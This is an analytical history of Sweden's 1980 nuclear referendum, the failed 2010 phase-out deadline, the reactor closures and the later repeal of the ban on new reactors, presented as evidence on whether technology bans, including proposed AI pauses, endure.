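# Sweden's 1980 nuclear phase-out and its reversal as evidence on whether technology bans last

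## What Swedes voted on in 1980 and what parliament decided

In an advisory referendum on 23 March 1980, Swedes chose among three proposals on nuclear power. In June the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, decided that all the country's nuclear power plants would close by 2010. It also limited the country to twelve reactors, which amounted to a ban on new ones. Ten reactors were still running in 2010, the year the Riksdag allowed replacement reactors. Since 2022, governments have backed expansion. The phase-out is evidence on whether democratic restrictions on a technology tend to weaken over time through delay, exceptions, non-enforcement or repeal, a question that also bears on proposals to pause AI development.

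### Oil, reactors and the Centre Party

Sweden has almost no fossil fuel of its own. At the time of the 1973–74 oil crisis, imported oil provided 75 percent of its energy according to the historian Arne Kaijser, in *The Referendum that Preserved Nuclear Power and Five Other Critical Events*, or 70 percent according to Lofstedt (1992), in *Saving Swedish Energy Policy*. Hydropower was the main domestic source, but conservationists wanted to keep the last wild rivers free of dams, so the country's largest environmental organisation had asked for nuclear power to be introduced faster. The King opened the first large commercial reactor, Oskarshamn 1, in May 1972. Power companies were then planning for 24 reactors by 1990, and hardly anyone objected.

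The physicist Hannes Alfvén did more than anyone to change this. He won the Nobel Prize in 1970 and sat on the board of the Atomic Energy Company, the state-controlled firm that developed Sweden's early reactors. While working in California, he met American scientists who were worried about reactor safety, radioactive waste and the spread of bomb material. A member of parliament introduced him to Thorbjörn Fälldin, leader of the Centre Party, then the second-largest party in the Riksdag. Fälldin became a dedicated opponent of nuclear power, and his party followed in 1973, the year Alfvén addressed its conference, according to *Opposition to nuclear power* by the state power company Vattenfall. The new position also suited the party's electoral needs. Its base was farmers and the countryside was losing people, but an environmental programme could attract voters in the cities.

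The governing Social Democrats tried and failed to defuse the issue in 1975 with an energy act that cut the programme to 13 reactors. In 1976 Fälldin told voters that he would not sit in a government that started more reactors. *Historien om avvecklingen som inte blivit av* (Karlsson 2016), a chronology written for the anti-nuclear movement, records this pledge alongside the events that followed. The non-socialist parties won the election for the first time in 44 years. The result was very close, and Kaijser thinks Fälldin's statements on nuclear power probably decided it.

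Fälldin's coalition partners, the Liberals and the Moderates (Sweden's conservative party), wanted the reactors. He gave way on one, Barsebäck 2. A 1977 law then required owners to show that they could handle spent fuel in a "totally safe" way before starting any more reactors. By October 1978 Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1 were ready for fuel, and the coalition parties could not agree whether the owners had met this requirement. Fälldin resigned, and the Liberals formed a minority government.

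### How the ballot came to have three options

The Communists proposed a referendum in 1975, but the other parties rejected it. In 1978 a dozen environmental, peace and political organisations formed the People's Campaign against Atomic Power, which began collecting signatures for a vote in early March 1979. The parties friendly to nuclear power replied that the subject was too complicated for a referendum. On 28 March an accident occurred at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. On 4 April Olof Palme, the Social Democratic leader and a long-standing supporter of nuclear power, agreed to a referendum, and the Moderates and Liberals quickly did the same.

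Palme denied that this was panic. In the campaign pamphlet *Energi för en säker och trygg framtid*, Palme (1980) pointed out that party congresses in 1975 and 1978 had promised a new review if the assessment of the risks changed, and that no careful inquiry into the accident could finish before the election of September 1979. Lofstedt attributes the move to Palme's fear of losing anti-nuclear voters to the Centre Party in that election. Both explanations may be true. The referendum did take nuclear power out of the election campaign, and Fälldin's side won the election again. Back in office, Fälldin (1979) announced in *Regeringsförklaringen 12 oktober 1979* that a minister without party ties would handle energy until the referendum. Meanwhile, four finished reactors stood without fuel because the Riksdag had postponed their start until after the vote.

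The People's Campaign had expected a choice between phasing nuclear power out and continuing to expand it. In December 1979, the five parties in the Riksdag instead agreed on three options, each of which promised a phase-out. Bergenäs (2009), in *Sweden Reverses Nuclear Phase-out Policy*, calls the missing option a major flaw, though he adds that none of the major parties wanted nuclear power indefinitely. After Three Mile Island, the Social Democrats had revised their policy, keeping the twelve reactors but adding a commitment to replace them afterwards. Palme gave four reasons for this commitment. Many people could not accept the risks, and he thought a government should respect their anxiety even if they were a minority. Uranium would eventually run out. Permanent reliance on it might lead Sweden to breeder reactors, which produce large amounts of plutonium. Renewable sources also looked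 more promising than they had a few years before.

The parties that agreed on twelve reactors at first shared one ballot option. Lofstedt attributes the later split into two to the Social Democrats' reluctance to share an option with the Moderates, the party of business. Norway's Social Democrats had warned them against doing so. In Norway's 1972 referendum on the European Common Market, the Norwegian party had campaigned on the same side as the Conservatives, and many of its voters then went on to vote Conservative in general elections. So the Swedish party added clauses to the text until the Moderates could no longer support it. According to Karlsson, the decisive clause was public ownership of power plants.

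### The three Lines

The ballots for Line 1 and Line 2 had the same text on the front. *Resultat från folkomröstningen om kärnkraft den 23 mars 1980* (Statistiska centralbyrån, 1980), the national statistics office's official count, gives it in full. Sweden would phase out nuclear power at the rate possible given its need for electricity to maintain employment and prosperity. To reduce dependence on oil, and until renewable sources became available, it would use at most the twelve reactors then in operation, finished or under construction, with no further expansion. Safety would decide the order in which the reactors closed.

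Under the additional text on the back of the Line 2 ballot, national and local government would own the nuclear plants and any other important new power stations, and the state would tax away excess profits from hydropower. The text also provided for stronger energy conservation, publicly led research on renewables, a safety study of every reactor, a local safety committee at every plant, and measures to keep direct electric heating out of new permanent housing.

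Under Line 3, Sweden would close its six operating reactors within ten years and never start the other six. It would also ban uranium mining and fuel reprocessing, and stop exporting reactors.

| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Moderates | Social Democrats, Liberals | Centre Party, Communists, Christian Democrats, People's Campaign |
| Reactors in use | At most twelve | At most twelve | The six already operating |
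| Closure | As electricity needs allow, no date | As electricity needs allow, no date | Within ten years |
| Public ownership of nuclear plants | No | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Votes | 904,968 | 1,869,344 | 1,846,911 |
| Share of valid votes | 18.9% | 39.1% | 38.7% |
| Share if blank votes are left out | 19.6% | 40.5% | 40.0% |

Each side received 18 million kronor of campaign money. Line 3 grew into a mass movement of several hundred thousand people, who knocked on doors and met in study circles. Kaijser writes that industry gave heavy financial support to the other two campaigns, which could fill the main newspapers with advertisements. Line 1's speakers talked a lot about growth and oil but very little about the phase-out on their own ballot. Line 2 used the phase-out in its slogan, "phasing out, but sensibly", and Palme told voters that a rapid closure would produce a "coal Sweden" while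 a slower one could build a "sun Sweden".

Turnout was 75.6 percent. Line 2 finished 22,433 votes ahead of Line 3, out of nearly 4.8 million. Blank ballots were cast by 157,103 people, or 3.3 percent, and Statistiska centralbyrån counted them as valid. Tables that exclude them therefore show a higher share for every Line, as in the last row above.

Who won depends on which Lines one adds together. Lines 1 and 2, which both supported running twelve reactors, took 58 percent of the vote, and Time magazine reported this as a clear pro-nuclear majority. Lines 2 and 3, which both campaigned on actually ending nuclear power, took 78 percent. Line 2 would have ended it after about 25 years and Line 3 within ten. Nearly 97 percent of voters chose a ballot that contained some kind of phase-out, since every ballot except a blank one did.

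The anti-nuclear side has never accepted the referendum's design. Folkkampanjen mot Kärnkraft-Kärnvapen's *The Referendum*, the movement's own account, describes it as political manipulation. Vote splitting would be a weak basis for that complaint, because the split divided the supporters of twelve reactors and nearly let Line 3 come first. The wording is a stronger basis, because a voter who wanted nuclear power gone eventually but worried about jobs in the meantime could choose Line 2 in good faith and help to double the number of reactors. The totals don't show how many of Line 2's 1.87 million voters were in that position.

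### Where 2010 came from

Swedish referendums of this kind are advisory. The Riksdag decides whether to hold one and how to turn the result into policy. Before 1980 it had held only three, on a ban on alcohol in 1922, on right-hand traffic in 1955 and on pensions in 1957.

The two Lines that together won a majority had given no closing date, which left the Riksdag a good deal to decide. The year 2010 was on none of the ballots, but Line 2's campaigners sometimes mentioned it, and they had published a separate phase-out plan that put a reactor's technical life at about 25 years. A few weeks after the vote, Fälldin's government put a bill to the Riksdag that also had no end year. The Social Democrats, in opposition, proposed one. Karlsson quotes their motion, which asked the Riksdag to establish that the last reactor would close by 2010. The Riksdag agreed in June 1980.

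The 2010 deadline came from adding 25 years, the economic life the Riksdag assumed for a reactor, to 1985, when the last two reactors were due to start. Lofstedt notes that the owners were writing off their reactors over the same 25 years, so in theory closure by 2010 would destroy no capital. That made the deadline cheap to adopt, but the deadline also depended on a guess about how long reactors would last. If they lasted longer than 25 years, closing them on time would mean giving up plants that still worked.

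The Riksdag set no schedule for closing individual reactors. If each had been required to close after 25 years of operation, the first closure would have been Oskarshamn 1 in 1997, 17 years after the decision, and the other five early reactors would have closed by 2002. The Riksdag listed the phase-out as one of four long-term energy goals, along with lower oil dependence, greater efficiency and a shift towards renewable sources.

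The Moderates did not vote for the closure deadline. In *med anledning av prop. 1987/88:90 om energipolitik inför 1990-talet*, a motion against early closures, Carl Bildt argued that the Riksdag should have kept to the text on 58 percent of the ballots, under which safety would govern the phase-out. He had a point about the deadline, but his quotation of that text omits the sentence that ruled out further expansion. The vote supported the ban on new reactors much more firmly than the deadline, because all three Lines contained the ban.

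### Twelve reactors and Kaijser's reading

The first thing to follow from the referendum was an expansion. Fälldin went on television still wearing his anti-nuclear button, Time reported, and promised to carry out the voters' will. Within weeks his government approved fuel for the four waiting reactors, and the state later paid the owners about 4 billion kronor for the delay. Forsmark 1 was on the grid by June 1980. The last two, Forsmark 3 and Oskarshamn 3, followed in March 1985, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden*, which dates the start of construction at Oskarshamn 3 to 1 May 1980, more than five weeks after a ballot that had counted it as already under way. (Such dates usually mark the first concrete, so site work may have begun earlier.)

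Sweden went from six reactors to twelve, and because the new ones were bigger, output roughly tripled. *Kärnkraften*, a Centre Party motion in the Riksdag, gives just over 20 terawatt-hours for the six and just over 64 for the twelve. Sweden now generated more nuclear power per person than any other country. Producers could not sell all of it at the going price, so Vattenfall cut its prices in 1983 and others did the same. About half of the new electricity went into heating houses, which is hard to reconcile with Line 2's clause on electric heating.

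Kaijser concludes from this that the referendum preserved nuclear power. Before the vote, the dispute over nuclear power had helped bring down two governments, and four finished reactors stood idle. Afterwards, the reactors' owners received their permits, and opponents found it hard to attack an expansion that a referendum had approved. Most activists left the People's Campaign, which had made no plans for defeat. In return, the nuclear side had conceded a closing date thirty years away, with no interim steps.

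In *Summary of the Swedish nuclear power referendum* (July 1980), Abrahamson and Johansson, who were close to the events, complained that some American sources had wrongly reported the vote as a general go-ahead. In their view, Swedes had decided that no more nuclear plants would be built and that none would be operating in about 25 years. That was a fair summary of official policy in the summer of 1980 and of what Palme had told Line 2's voters. It describes the Line 1 and Line 2 ballots much less well, because they made the phase-out depend on electricity needs and set no date for it.

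For the decade after the vote, Kaijser has the stronger argument, because his claim is about what the referendum did rather than what voters hoped for. It is harder to say how much the referendum did by itself. The three parties that favoured nuclear power already held a large majority in the Riksdag. The Liberal government had introduced a bill for twelve reactors in the spring of 1979, and Palme recalled that a broad majority had seemed within reach until the accident in Pennsylvania. The three parties might well have got their twelve reactors without a referendum, but a parliamentary vote could hardly have quieted the debate as the referendum did.

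The ban on new reactors, the nuclear side's one apparent loss, stopped very little in its first years that anyone was trying to build. In 1972 the industry was planning for 24 reactors, but most of those plans were gone by 1980. The 1975 act had already reduced the programme to 13, so the ceiling of 12 removed only one more. ASEA-Atom, the Swedish manufacturer, received no orders from anywhere after 1976, and electricity demand in the 1980s fell short of the old forecasts.

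## Why the 2010 deadline failed and why six reactors still closed

For several years after 1980, nobody had to act on the closure deadline because the Riksdag had set no dates for individual reactors. The Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 changed that. No country outside the Soviet Union received more of the fallout than Sweden, and Kaijser writes that reindeer herders had to discard 80 percent of their animals in the following year. Lofstedt cites a 1986 survey in which 60 percent of Swedes opposed nuclear power.

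### The "irreversible" decision

Birgitta Dahl, the Social Democratic energy minister, had spoken for Line 2 in many of the 1980 debates. After Chernobyl she asked the heads of four state agencies to investigate. They reported that the accident did not change earlier assessments of the risk in Sweden, and that closing all the reactors immediately would severely damage the economy. Dahl instead proposed starting the phase-out early.

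According to the government bill *Lag om kärnkraftens avveckling* (Regeringen, 1997), the Riksdag accepted a declaration of intent in 1987 to close one reactor in 1993–95 and another in 1994–96. In the spring of 1988 it settled on 1995 and 1996, with one closure at Barsebäck and one at Ringhals. (Kaijser gives both 1994 and 1995 for the first closure; the bill supports 1995.) Dahl then called the decision "irreversible", but the Riksdag had kept the choice of reactors for itself and scheduled a review for 1990 to establish what new supply the country would need to avoid shortages and protect industries that used a lot of power.

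The same spring, the Riksdag's industry committee reviewed the reasoning behind the 2010 deadline and found that the manufacturers had designed the reactors to last at least 40 years, not 25. The committee kept the deadline anyway because it considered it a reasonable period for rebuilding the energy system, but it did not settle who would bear the loss from closing the reactors early.

The government also had no legal means of closing a safe reactor. The Riksdag had set the 2010 deadline as a goal for national policy, and the companies that owned the reactors had no duty to meet it. In 1988 a ministry memorandum suggested giving the government the power to revoke licences. Owners would be compensated only if a reactor closed within 25 years of start-up, and not for lost profit. The proposal had a mixed reception, and no bill followed. Most operating licences were due to expire in 2010 at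 the latest, but two court rulings in 1990 implied that these dates were only safety checkpoints, and that the state could hardly refuse an extension to an owner who met the safety rules.

### Unions, industry and the price of power

In August 1989 Stig Malm and Rune Molin, the leaders of the trade union confederation LO, said that an early phase-out would at least double electricity prices and cause serious unemployment. Molin had been Line 2's main spokesman, so the camp that had promised to phase out nuclear power "sensibly" was now divided.

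Wikdahl (1991), in *Sweden*, also cites an estimate by Swedish authorities that industry's electricity costs would double. Wikdahl was an energy consultant and clearly sympathetic to nuclear power, but he explains well why the claim was so effective. At many paper and steel companies, the electricity bill was at least as large as the profit, so doubling it would wipe the profit out. These companies were often the main employer in their area, particularly in the north. A public relations company owned by industrial power users took this calculation to employees and local politicians. Wikdahl thinks the unions' campaign in the autumn of 1989 did more than anything else to turn public opinion, though he gives no figure for the jobs at risk.

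His argument for a doubling starts from nuclear power's half share of Swedish electricity, so it applies to the loss of all twelve reactors, but the Riksdag had decided to close only two. On the capacities he lists, those two made up about 15 percent of nuclear power and perhaps 8 percent of the country's electricity, so doubling was a poor guide to the cost of the 1988 decision. Companies could still reasonably worry about later closures, because a paper mill takes decades to pay for itself and 2010 was only twenty years away. According to Lofstedt, uncertainty about policy sometimes kept Swedish power companies from offering heavy industry contracts longer than two years, while suppliers in Norway and France offered contracts of 20 to 25 years. The forestry groups Stora, MODO and SCA threatened to move production abroad.

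Forecasts of the price of a renewable replacement differed even more. Lofstedt found that people in the nuclear and power-intensive industries expected price increases of over 200 percent, while environmental groups and the Green Party expected none. The estimates matched each group's interests so closely that it is hard to put much trust in either end of the range.

### Why there was no replacement

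Cheap electricity had made the phase-out harder. Real prices fell from 1978 to 1986, and the government cut the electricity tax in 1984 while power companies were promoting electric heating. By 1989 heating took 27 of the 138 terawatt-hours of electricity Sweden used. Low prices also gave companies little reason to save power or invest in new sources. In 1978 planners had expected 2,000 gigawatt-hours of wind power and 3,000 of solar by 1990, but Lofstedt puts the actual figures at 4.6 and 25.

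Sweden could technically have matched the output of six reactors by damming its last four large free-flowing rivers, which would have yielded about 35 terawatt-hours, but a 1987 law protected them. Coal and gas were restricted by a 1988 decision that carbon dioxide emissions should not rise above that year's level. Lofstedt thinks the backers of this cap wanted to stop Dahl from replacing reactors with fossil fuels. That may have been the Moderates' motive, but it would be a strange one for the Greens and Communists, whom he also lists as supporters. When power companies tried to build fossil-fuelled plants beside the reactors, local residents protested, and in one case the municipality vetoed the plan.

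Anti-nuclear pressure was weak by then. Ten thousand people gathered in Stockholm in May 1986 to demand that the phase-out start immediately, but the movement's revival did not last. Kaijser judges that the People's Campaign had little political weight by 1988. In July 1990, 47 percent of Swedes favoured nuclear power and 35 percent opposed it.

In January 1990 the prime minister, Ingvar Carlsson, took the energy portfolio from Dahl and gave it to Molin. Molin negotiated with the Centre Party and the Liberals, and early in 1991 the three parties agreed to abandon the closures planned for 1995 and 1996. The Riksdag approved this in the spring, so the Social Democrats had reversed their own policy before they lost the election that September. Under the new guidelines, the start and pace of the phase-out would depend on energy savings, environmentally acceptable new supply, and internationally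 competitive prices. This let the Centre Party tell its voters that closures might still begin in 1995, and the Liberals tell theirs that nothing would close until long after 2010.

Jobs and prices probably mattered more to the negotiators than the climate did. Kaijser mentions climate change as one argument for the delay, but Lofstedt reports that the same agreement replaced the carbon dioxide cap with a single cap on all greenhouse gases. Since Sweden was already phasing out CFCs, which counted towards the total, carbon dioxide emissions could rise by 20 percent.

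### The "thought ban"

The law on new reactors also became stricter in 1987, when the Riksdag added section 6 to the Nuclear Activities Act of 1984, which governs reactor licences. The section prohibited anyone from preparing construction drawings, calculating costs, ordering equipment or taking other preparatory steps to build a nuclear reactor in Sweden (quoted in *Ändring i lagen om kärnteknisk verksamhet*, a motion for repeal by the Moderate politician Gunnar Hökmark). Offenders risked a fine or up to two years in prison. *Kärnsäkerhet och strålskydd*, a 2006 Liberal motion by Fremling, compared this with the penalty for causing another person's death. Critics called the section the "thought ban" and considered it an attack on free speech.

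The section applied only to work toward building a reactor in Sweden, and the documents behind it made clear that technical safety work could continue. But many people in Sweden believed it banned all nuclear research. In Regeringen's *Kärnsäkerhet och strålskydd* (2006), a Social Democratic government concluded that the section seemed to have no practical effect except to obstruct this safety work. Uppsala University agreed, and a professional association reported that state funders appeared to be withholding money from nuclear research. Folkkampanjen mot Kärnkraft-Kärnvapen wanted to keep the section as a political statement against nuclear power.

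The Riksdag repealed section 6 from 1 July 2006, but new reactors remained banned because section 5a of the same Act still prevented the government from licensing one. The government argued that the repeal was safe partly because companies were unlikely to spend much on preparing a reactor without any prospect of a licence. The same reasoning suggests that section 6 had added very little to the ban.

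### How Barsebäck came to close

The Riksdag gave up the 2010 deadline in June 1997, in the same decision that led to the first closures. A parliamentary commission had recommended both steps in 1995. It advised against setting a year for closing the last reactor, but thought that one reactor could close within the parliamentary term without much effect on the power supply. In February 1997 the Social Democrats, the Centre Party and the Left Party (the former Communists) agreed on a similar plan. Kaijser names the Greens instead of the Centre Party, but this is inconsistent with the government's bill. The three parties accepted that closing every reactor by 2010 would cause problems for employment, welfare, competitiveness and the environment. They also planned to close one reactor by July 1998 and another by July 2001.

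The Centre Party had lost the 2010 deadline but secured the closure of two reactors. In the Riksdag's record of the debate on the resulting law, the Moderate Mikael Odenberg recalled that Prime Minister Göran Persson had given the Centre Party's leader dinner about a year earlier, and called it an unusually expensive meal.

Under the phase-out law, in force from January 1998, the government could end the right to operate any reactor when this best served the conversion of the energy system. It had to consider the reactor's location and factors such as age, design and importance for the power supply. The parties had agreed to begin with the reactors in the most questionable places. This meant Barsebäck, 20 kilometres from Copenhagen. According to Power Technology, the Danish government had long urged Sweden to close it. On the ballots for Lines 1 and 2, safety was supposed to decide the order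 of closure. An accident near a large city does more harm, but nobody had shown that Barsebäck was more likely to have one than the other plants.

The law also made closure expensive. It entitled owners to compensation for their full loss, assuming a reactor could run for 40 years. Because Barsebäck 1 had started in 1975, closing it in 1999 would mean compensating its owner for more than fifteen years of lost operation, compared with less than one year under the 25-year rule in the 1988 memorandum.

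Barsebäck's owner, the power company Sydkraft, fought the closure in court while negotiating with the government, according to its *Report on operations for the year ended December 31, 1999*. The Supreme Administrative Court let the order stand in June 1999, and Barsebäck 1 shut down on 30 November, the day the parties signed a settlement. Sydkraft took its compensation in electricity. Under *Barsebäck*, its joint statement with the government and Vattenfall, it would receive the same amount of replacement power from Vattenfall's Ringhals plant, at the same cost and with the same environmental impact. The two plants merged into one group, in which Sydkraft held 25.8 percent, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The state paid Vattenfall about 2.6 billion kronor in compensation. The Riksdag put the other costs, for running Barsebäck 2 on its own and maintaining the closed reactor,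 at 3.3 billion kronor over 18 years.

Barsebäck 2 could close only if Sweden made up for the lost electricity, and it missed its target date of July 2001. SKGS (2003), which represented electricity users in heavy industry, argued that the government had still met none of the Riksdag's conditions. In its view, supplies were tight, prices would rise, and the replacement power would come from coal plants in Denmark, Germany and Poland. SKGS had an interest in low prices, but its point about coal was a serious objection to a policy with environmental aims.

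The government closed Barsebäck 2 on 31 May 2005. Vattenfall received 4.1 billion kronor, and the state paid about 1.5 billion more for shutdown and service costs up to 2017, when the reactor would have turned 40. NS Energy puts the net cost at 3.2 billion, because the state no longer had to pay for running Barsebäck 2 alone. Together the two closures cost the state roughly 9 billion kronor. Most of the other ten reactors were larger, so closing all ten on the same terms would have cost far more, and no government ordered it.

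### The four closures decided in 2015

In May 2015 the owners of Ringhals decided to close their two oldest reactors by 2020. The owners of Oskarshamn did the same in October. No government had ordered these closures, and the owners received no compensation.

| Reactor | Closed | Who decided | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barsebäck 1 | 30 November 1999 | Government, under the 1997 law | Conversion of the energy system; location |
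| Barsebäck 2 | 31 May 2005 | Government, under the 1997 law | Conversion of the energy system; location |
| Oskarshamn 2 | December 2016 (idle since 2013) | Owners, led by E.ON | Unprofitable |
| Oskarshamn 1 | June 2017 | Owners, led by E.ON | Unprofitable |
| Ringhals 2 | 30 December 2019 | Owners, led by Vattenfall | Unprofitable |
| Ringhals 1 | 31 December 2020 | Owners, led by Vattenfall | Unprofitable |

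Kaijser attributes the 2015 decisions to several years of low electricity prices and the cost of replacing worn-out components and meeting stricter safety rules introduced after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The most expensive new rule required every reactor running after 2020 to have independent core cooling, a separate system that cools the fuel if the ordinary ones fail. Three of the four reactors would be about 45 years old when they closed, which left little time to earn back the investment.

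The owners also paid a tax that applied only to nuclear power. Since 2000 the state had charged it on each reactor's licensed heat output, so the tax did not fall when electricity prices did. A government of Social Democrats and Greens raised the rate by 17 percent in August 2015, to 14,770 kronor per megawatt per month. For a reactor that ran normally, this came to about 7 öre (0.07 kronor) per kilowatt-hour, when the wholesale price was around 20 öre.

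Politicians on the right have argued that this tax made the closures political. They can also point out that the state owns Vattenfall, the majority owner of Ringhals. The Social Democrats and Greens replied that the companies had made commercial decisions. Kaijser mostly agrees with them but adds that taxes and subsidies can substantially affect which decisions make commercial sense.

Low electricity prices first put the four oldest reactors at risk, though the tax may well have decided how many reactors were worth upgrading. At a third of the selling price, the tax was a heavy burden on old reactors, but the 2015 increase added only about 1 öre, and a centre-right government had also raised it in 2008. The wholesale price had fallen by more than 20 öre since 2011, about three times the whole tax. Five parties agreed in June 2016 to abolish the tax, and it ended in January 2018, while the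 two Ringhals reactors due to close were still running. Vattenfall closed them anyway, but by then it had planned for years without them and had not installed the new cooling system, so an earlier repeal might have made a difference. The owners of the six younger reactors did pay for independent core cooling after the 2016 agreement.

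## How the ban on new reactors was repealed

In 2006 Sweden repealed the "thought ban", which had barred companies from planning new reactors, but the government still could not license any. The ban on new reactors lasted until 2010, when the Centre Party, which had once led the fight against nuclear power, helped end it.

### The bargain of 2009

In February 2009 the four parties in the centre-right government agreed on a new policy. Companies could replace worn-out reactors with new ones on the same sites, but Sweden could have no more than ten. According to *Energy Opinion Compared Across Time and Space*, by the political scientists Holmberg and Hedberg, the Moderates had never "really" supported a phase-out, and the Liberals had stopped supporting it in the mid-1990s. The Centre Party and the Christian Democrats gave up the most, because both had backed Line 3 in the referendum and had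 supported the phase-out ever since.

The Local reported that the government announced the repeal as part of an ambitious climate programme. In *Anförande i debatt om ny kärnkraftverk*, the environment minister, Carlgren (2010), told the Riksdag that it could now climb out of the old trenches and unite the country around a stable energy supply and a big investment in renewables. Carlgren belonged to the Centre Party and had signed the bill with the prime minister, Fredrik Reinfeldt.

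Riksdagen's text of the bill, dated 18 March 2010, required each new reactor to replace an existing one and to stand at an existing site. The owner had to shut the old reactor permanently by the time the new one started. The Social Democrats, the Left Party and the Greens jointly moved to reject the bill. In *Motion till riksdagen 2009/10:N15* (Eneroth), they emphasised that the bill would allow ten new reactors.

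Three Centre Party members also objected. Selin Lindgren and Ternström complained in *Motion till riksdagen 2009/10:N16* that the bill did not discuss how reactor plutonium might spread nuclear weapons, one of the worries Alfvén had brought home from California almost forty years earlier. In *Motion till riksdagen 2009/10:N17*, Bergström wanted to keep the ban for the rest of the parliamentary term and rule out any direct or indirect subsidy for nuclear power.

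The government could not easily ignore them. A party breakdown of another vote in Riksdagen's *Prot. 2009/10:139* (2010), the minutes for 17 June, implies that the governing parties had 177 seats and the opposition 171, with one held by an independent. If three government members had changed sides, each camp would have had 174. After eight hours of debate that day, the bill passed by 174 votes to 172 with three members absent, according to AFP's *Swedish parliament approves nuclear plant replacements* (2010).

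The anti-nuclear network WISE traces the ban on state subsidies to Bergström's motion, which the parliamentary committee had to answer. The same package raised the insurance required of reactor owners from 3 billion to 12 billion kronor and made their liability for accidents unlimited.

The nuclear industry was not entirely happy with the result. World Nuclear News' *New phase for Swedish nuclear* called the remaining restrictions arbitrary. A company that could build only one reactor for each one it closed would choose the largest design available, so the rule left little room for small reactors. None of the ten existing reactors should need replacing before the 2030s anyway. The article also questioned whether the law would last. This doubt was reasonable, since an election was three months away and RNZ's *Swedish parliament votes to install new nuclear reactors* (2010) reported that the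 Social Democrats said they would rescind the law.

### Whether parties led voters or followed them

Holmberg and Hedberg track opinion with two questions. The first is whether people are on the whole for or against nuclear power, or have no decided opinion. From 1976 to 2006, the share against fell from 46 to 31 percent, and the share in favour rose from 29 to 51 percent.

The second comes from the SOM Institute, which runs an annual postal survey at the University of Gothenburg, and concerns long-term use. People can choose to abolish nuclear power very soon, to abolish it when the present reactors wear out, to keep and modernise the reactors without building more, or to build additional ones. They can also answer that they have no definite opinion. Combining the two answers on each side gives these results:

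| Year | Abolish | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 (comparable figure) | 66% | 30% |
| 1986, after Chernobyl | 75% | 12% |
| 1998 | 57% | 26% |
| 2002 | 39% | 39% |
| 2005 | 33% | 50% |
| 2008 | 31% | 51% |

In the 1990s, poll results depended heavily on how the question was worded. In 1998 more voters called themselves supporters of nuclear power than opponents, by 45 percent to 33, while the SOM survey found a clear majority for abolishing it in the long run. Many people evidently held both views and wanted to run the reactors until they wore out, which was close to what Line 2 had offered.

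Support for the phase-out fell fastest while Sweden was closing Barsebäck. The timing doesn't prove that the closures caused the fall, but the closures were unpopular. In 2004 the polling company Temo found that 60 percent of respondents thought closing Barsebäck 2 was bad and 29 percent thought it was good.

In the 1970s the parties clearly led their supporters' opinions on nuclear power. Social Democratic and Centre Party supporters had very similar views in 1974, and moved apart in 1975 after their parties took opposite positions. The Moderates and Liberals kept quiet about nuclear power during the 1976 campaign and came out strongly for it afterwards. Within half a year, opposition fell from 58 to 31 percent among Moderate supporters and from 64 to 35 percent among Liberals. Fälldin's broken promise on Barsebäck 2 probably contributed, but opinion moved most among supporters of the two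 parties that had started to campaign for nuclear power.

The later shift away from the phase-out was more mixed:

| Party | When the party gave up the phase-out or accepted new reactors | When more of its sympathisers wanted to use nuclear power than abolish it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Mid-1990s | 2002 |
| Christian Democrats | 2009 | 2000 |
| Centre Party | 2009 | 2007, but not in 2008 |
| Social Democrats | 2016 | 2003 |

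The Liberals changed their position on nuclear power before their voters did, while the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats changed theirs years after their voters. Among Centre Party sympathisers, support for abolishing nuclear power fell from 89 percent in 1986 to 48 percent in 2008, when 37 percent wanted to use it. The Centre Party's leaders therefore moved slightly before their supporters, but much of that opposition had already gone.

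None of this amounted to public demand for new reactors, since only 21 percent wanted more of them in 2008. The SOM question did not offer replacing old reactors with new ones as an answer, so it is hard to say how many people supported the replacement rule. Figures from before the repeal also can't show who led the turn towards expansion after 2022.

### Setting aside a referendum

The 1980 referendum was advisory, so it did not legally bind the Riksdag, although Nuclear Engineering International described the repeal as "in defiance" of the vote. The Riksdag had also overruled voters before. A large majority voted against right-hand traffic in 1955, but Sweden switched to it in 1967.

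It is harder to say whether the Riksdag should have held another referendum. Thirty years had passed, nobody under 48 had been old enough to vote in 1980, and opinion on the phase-out had reversed. But the ban on new reactors was the one policy on all three ballots, and the 66 percent who wanted to abolish nuclear power in 1980 far exceeded Line 3's share of the vote, so many Line 2 voters must have wanted the phase-out on their ballot. The two-vote margin in parliament looks thin compared with that support. In *Anförande i debatt om ny kärnkraftverk*, the Green spokesperson Wetterstrand (2010) questioned how the Riksdag was making a decision that could tie Sweden to nuclear power for at least another hundred years.

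The timetable partly weakens this objection, because voters had a chance to stop the repeal before it took effect in January 2011. In the September 2010 election, those who wanted to keep the ban could choose parties that had promised to restore it. The centre-right government lost its majority but stayed in office, and the law took effect. An election covers many issues at once, so this was a weaker test than a second referendum would have been.

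### From permission to support

The Social Democrats returned to power in 2014, in coalition with the Greens, and did not restore the ban. In the energy agreement of June 2016, the two governing parties joined the Moderates, the Centre Party and the Christian Democrats in keeping the replacement rule and ending the capacity tax. The five parties set a target of 100 percent renewable electricity by 2040 and specified that this was not a deadline for closing reactors. Each side could claim a gain from the compromise, but it gave investors little encouragement, because a reactor started in the 2030s would have had to earn back its cost over decades when official policy was to get electricity from other sources.

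Low electricity prices were a bigger obstacle. They were leading owners to close existing reactors, and building a new reactor costs far more than running an old one. The 2010 decision had also ruled out subsidies, so companies had no commercial reason to build the reactors it allowed.

The Moderates and Christian Democrats left the agreement in 2019. After the 2022 election, the Moderate leader, Ulf Kristersson, formed a government with the Christian Democrats and Liberals that relied on the support of the Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party that strongly favours nuclear power. The new government then removed the 2010 limits. In June 2023 the target changed from renewable to "fossil-free" electricity, which includes nuclear power. According to World Nuclear Association, the government planned the equivalent of ten new reactors by 2045, including small ones. In January 2024 the law dropped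 the cap of ten reactors and the restriction to existing sites. In June 2026 the Riksdag voted to open more places along the coast to new reactors, according to Regeringskansliet's *Fler möjliga platser för ny kärnkraft vid Sveriges kust* (2026).

The ban on subsidies, which had been Bergström's condition, ended in 2025. That May the Riksdag approved state loans for up to about 5,000 megawatts of new capacity, equivalent to four large reactors, and a guaranteed price for their electricity. Companies could apply from August.

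Even so, in October 2026, sixteen years after the repeal, no reactor was under construction in Sweden.

### Videberg Kraft

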